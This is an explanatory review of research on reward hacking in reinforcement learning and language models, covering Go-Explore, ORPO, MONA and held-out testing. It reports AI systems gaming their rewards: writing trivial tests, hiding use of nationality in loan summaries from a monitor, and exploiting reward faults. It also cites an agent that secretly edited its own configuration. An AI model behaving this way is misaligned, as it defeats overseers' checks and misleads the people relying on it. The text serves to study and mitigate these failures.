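The medium and hard scenarios both last five simulated seconds, but the hard one divides that time into twice as many decisions, so the comparison shows fairly directly that Go-Explore handles long sequences better. But in the easy scenario Go-Explore found the least likely collisions of the three methods, and in the medium one tree search found likelier collisions than Go-Explore did. The researchers then ran the backward algorithm on every collision found, and each time it produced a more likely one.

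Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress tests tend to find the same types of collision repeatedly, and to find collisions the car could not have avoided, which don't reveal a fault in the car. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a larger and more varied set of collisions.

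In Technology Networks' *Algorithm Racks Up Superhuman Scores in 55 Classic Atari Games*, Joost Huizinga, one of Go-Explore's inventors, said the use that excited him most was finding weaknesses in automated systems. Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed in their 2019 paper that a wide range of simulated catastrophes could be used to train agents to act more carefully in the real world, especially while they are still learning. An archive is useful for this because it can keep an example of each kind of catastrophe instead of only the worst one. No experiment has tested the proposal, and the problems that Corso and colleagues found would probably affect it too. An agent trained on many unavoidable collisions might learn never to set off, like the motionless Pitfall agent.

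### Controlling what the search keeps

During the search, a designer can make a known shortcut less attractive, as Go-Explore's preference for later levels did for the treasure room curse.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, propose a benchmark for a more general ability, which they call selective discovery. Given lists of desirable and undesirable niches in an archive, the program would have to find high-scoring solutions for the desirable niches without ever discovering any for the undesirable ones. A simpler version asks for as many different policies as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because the program has to predict which regions are bad before it enters them.

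They also suggest letting people guide the search by choosing which candidates to develop. People can't make millions of choices, so a model trained on human preferences might have to choose for them. But that model would be another proxy, and a search could exploit its errors, as happened with the safety classifier in Rainbow Teaming.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an automatic filter for agents that learn from a replay buffer. Whenever a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted, the program runs a test:

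1. Make two copies of the agent.
2. Train one copy on the existing buffer, and the other on the buffer plus the new experience, for the same number of updates.
3. Let both copies act, and score their behaviour with the original agent's estimates.
4. Keep the experience if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

The score for $n$ steps of behaviour is

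$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where $\hat R$ is the reward that the agent's model predicts and $\hat Q$ is its estimate of the return after that.

In one test world, the agent is supposed to move a box upward, but a faulty square at the bottom gives 5 points when pressed. Repeatedly collecting these points moves the box down. The old estimates give a low score to behaviour that moves the box down, so the filter discards the experience. In another version, the agent can collect the points and still move the box up, and the filter discards nothing.

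Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faults. The filter's main weakness is that it needs some initial data without shortcuts. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected this data in copies with the fault removed, which is possible only if the designer already knows about the fault. For the robots, random movements were enough because the faults were hard to trigger by chance. Triggering one of them required keeping the arm in a small region for 15 consecutive frames.

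The filter would also reject a legitimate discovery if pursuing it meant giving up something that has a high value under the old estimates. Because the episode restarts after a rejection, the agent can't explore beyond that point.

### Inspecting trajectories before training

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a shortcut as soon as the agent finds it, so the policy may already include the shortcut by the time someone notices it. In the two-phase version of Go-Explore, the search produces only recordings, which a designer can replay exactly, compare and delete before any policy learns from them. The filter for the treasure room curse worked at this stage. Removing shortcuts before training could matter even more for language models, because rewarding exploits in training can also affect behaviour on other tasks, as in Anthropic's study.

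The inspection can be quick if it covers only the recordings chosen for training. The Pitfall recordings last about nine minutes each, so a person could watch ten of them in an hour and a half. Starting with the highest-scoring recordings also helps, because a shortcut that raises the score tends to appear in them. The treasure room curse appeared in the best recording from 51 of 57 runs, so a person who watched the best recordings from two randomly chosen runs would have had a 99% chance of seeing it at least once.

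The search of the city map produced an archive of about 200,000 positions, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take more than 550 hours. A designer who checks only the best recordings may reject them and then find that the shortcut has replaced the legitimate routes in the same cells. Automatic comparisons like the one with the navigation mesh can reduce how much people need to check, but only for the faults they cover.

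The inspector also has to recognise a shortcut when they see it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues watched their Q*bert agent's score climb towards a million and couldn't explain why. Brilliant play can also look like a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's unconventional Move 37 against Lee Sedol at first looked like a blunder to top players. An inspector who deleted every strange recording would lose such discoveries.

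Even if the recordings contain no shortcuts, the agent can leave the recorded route during training and could still find one. Policy-based Go-Explore trains its policy during the search, so there is no stage between search and training at which to check the recordings.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Policy training therefore needs limits of its own. One option is to penalise the agent for behaving very differently from a policy that the designer already trusts. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call this the base policy. They assume that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Shortcuts often lie outside those situations, where the correlation can break down. Their method, ORPO, chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

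$$J(\pi, \tilde R) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward, weighted towards earlier steps by discounting, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. The occupancy $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with the same weighting. The penalty compares the two policies' occupancies:

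$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Suppose the base policy is a trusted driver who is stopped 1% of the time, and $r$ is 0.8. The penalty is about $0.06\sigma$ for a new policy that is stopped 2% of the time and about $3\sigma$ for one that is stopped half the time. Blocking a highway entrance by stopping that often would therefore have to raise the average proxy reward by about three standard deviations to outweigh the penalty. If the base policy never stopped, the penalty for stopping would be infinite.

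Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty instead, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this penalty can miss a gradual drift. In their diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities but eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

They tested several penalties on proxies that lead to reward hacking when training has no limit. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

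| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

ORPO beat the base policy on every task. But each result comes from the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't be sure of choosing that strength.

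Keeping a policy close to the base policy can also limit how much it improves on the true reward. In the pandemic task, ORPO closed only about 11% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, compared with about 84% in traffic and 86% in glucose control. The limitation could be more severe for a method like Go-Explore, which is designed to reach places that existing policies never visit. If the base policy never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a strict penalty would prevent the treasure room curse but also keep the agent out of every later room.

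Two 2026 papers try to improve on these penalties. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train for the worst case among all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, their agent maximises

$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

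In five environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's. But the correlation doesn't limit the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the method doesn't make exploring those states any safer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn. It instead steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the policy changes slightly, on the grounds that the proxy is more accurate for such policies.

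### Optimising one step at a time

MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, limits how far ahead training looks instead of how far the policy may move. An ordinary agent learns from the rewards that follow an action, so it can learn to take an early step only because that step makes a later exploit possible. MONA replaces the future rewards with a judgement made in advance. The agent chooses its action $a$ in the current state $s_i$ to maximise

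$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The agent can still follow long plans, but training encourages only steps that look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a language model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. It scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. MONA worked by giving the test-writing step no credit for the easy reward that followed. It did not work by narrowing exploration,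 since both versions tried the exploit during training.

Approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each one using only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and MONA prevented this. But when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hints came back.

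MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits, such as code that looks up the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make a discovery like Move 37 difficult or impossible, because people did not see the point of the move in advance. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider the risks limited.

This drawback is especially serious when rewards are sparse. If training looks only one step ahead, the reward for reaching a key 500 actions away doesn't affect how the agent learns the first 499, so the overseer's approval has to guide the agent the whole way. A longer horizon helps when approval is unreliable, but it can also let the agent learn the exploit again. Farquhar and colleagues saw both effects in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and get rewarded for two.

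*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested MONA with approval supplied by a trained model. In the original experiments, agents hacked in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, they never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, after training for 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that can barely do the task has little opportunity to exploit it, so this result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

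### Testing on a separate measure

After training, a designer can test the policy with a measure that was not used to produce it. Farquhar and colleagues did this with separate programming tests. In their loan experiment, a monitor penalised mentions of nationality during training. By the end, the average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, so someone looking only at the monitor would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that it was still using nationality.

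The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training, rather than having learned from the monitor to hide its reasoning. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used hints instead.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman suggest training a policy in one simulator and testing it in a more accurate one before using it in the real world. A policy that depends on a quirk of the training simulator should fail the test. The test will miss any fault that both simulators share, and it only approximates a real-world trial.

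Such tests also become less reliable with repeated use. If a designer tests 50 versions of a policy and keeps the one that does best, this selection can favour a policy that exploits flaws in the test. A final check needs a measure that the designer did not use to choose the policy.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman ask how much designers can control a search that is supposed to surprise them. They compare two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another. The open society is likely to make more progress, but it may also discover and spread better weapons. The controlled society avoids some of that danger but may never develop the technology.

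The paper is mainly about open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed goal. The designer of such a search sets the incentives and the environment but doesn't specify the product, so control is indirect. The paper finds mixed evidence on how well indirect control works. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control pests damaged the ecosystem without solving the pest problem. The paper makes few confident recommendations.

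In Go, a strong penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged useful discoveries. According to an account by its co-creator David Silver that Dharna and colleagues quote, AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years. It then abandoned some of them for its own, which human players now study. The reward in Go is simply winning, so an unfamiliar winning strategy is a good one. When the reward may be flawed, an unfamiliar high-scoring strategy could be either a discovery or a shortcut, so there is a better case for accepting less discovery in return for more control.

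Dharna and colleagues favour well-defined objectives, rigorous verification and human judgement over limits on creativity itself. This works best when checking a result is much easier than finding it and the result stays fixed after the check. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out that safety tests can stop being valid for an agent that keeps changing. They cite reports of an agent that scheduled a nightly task to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its user did not notice the change in its behaviour for two weeks.
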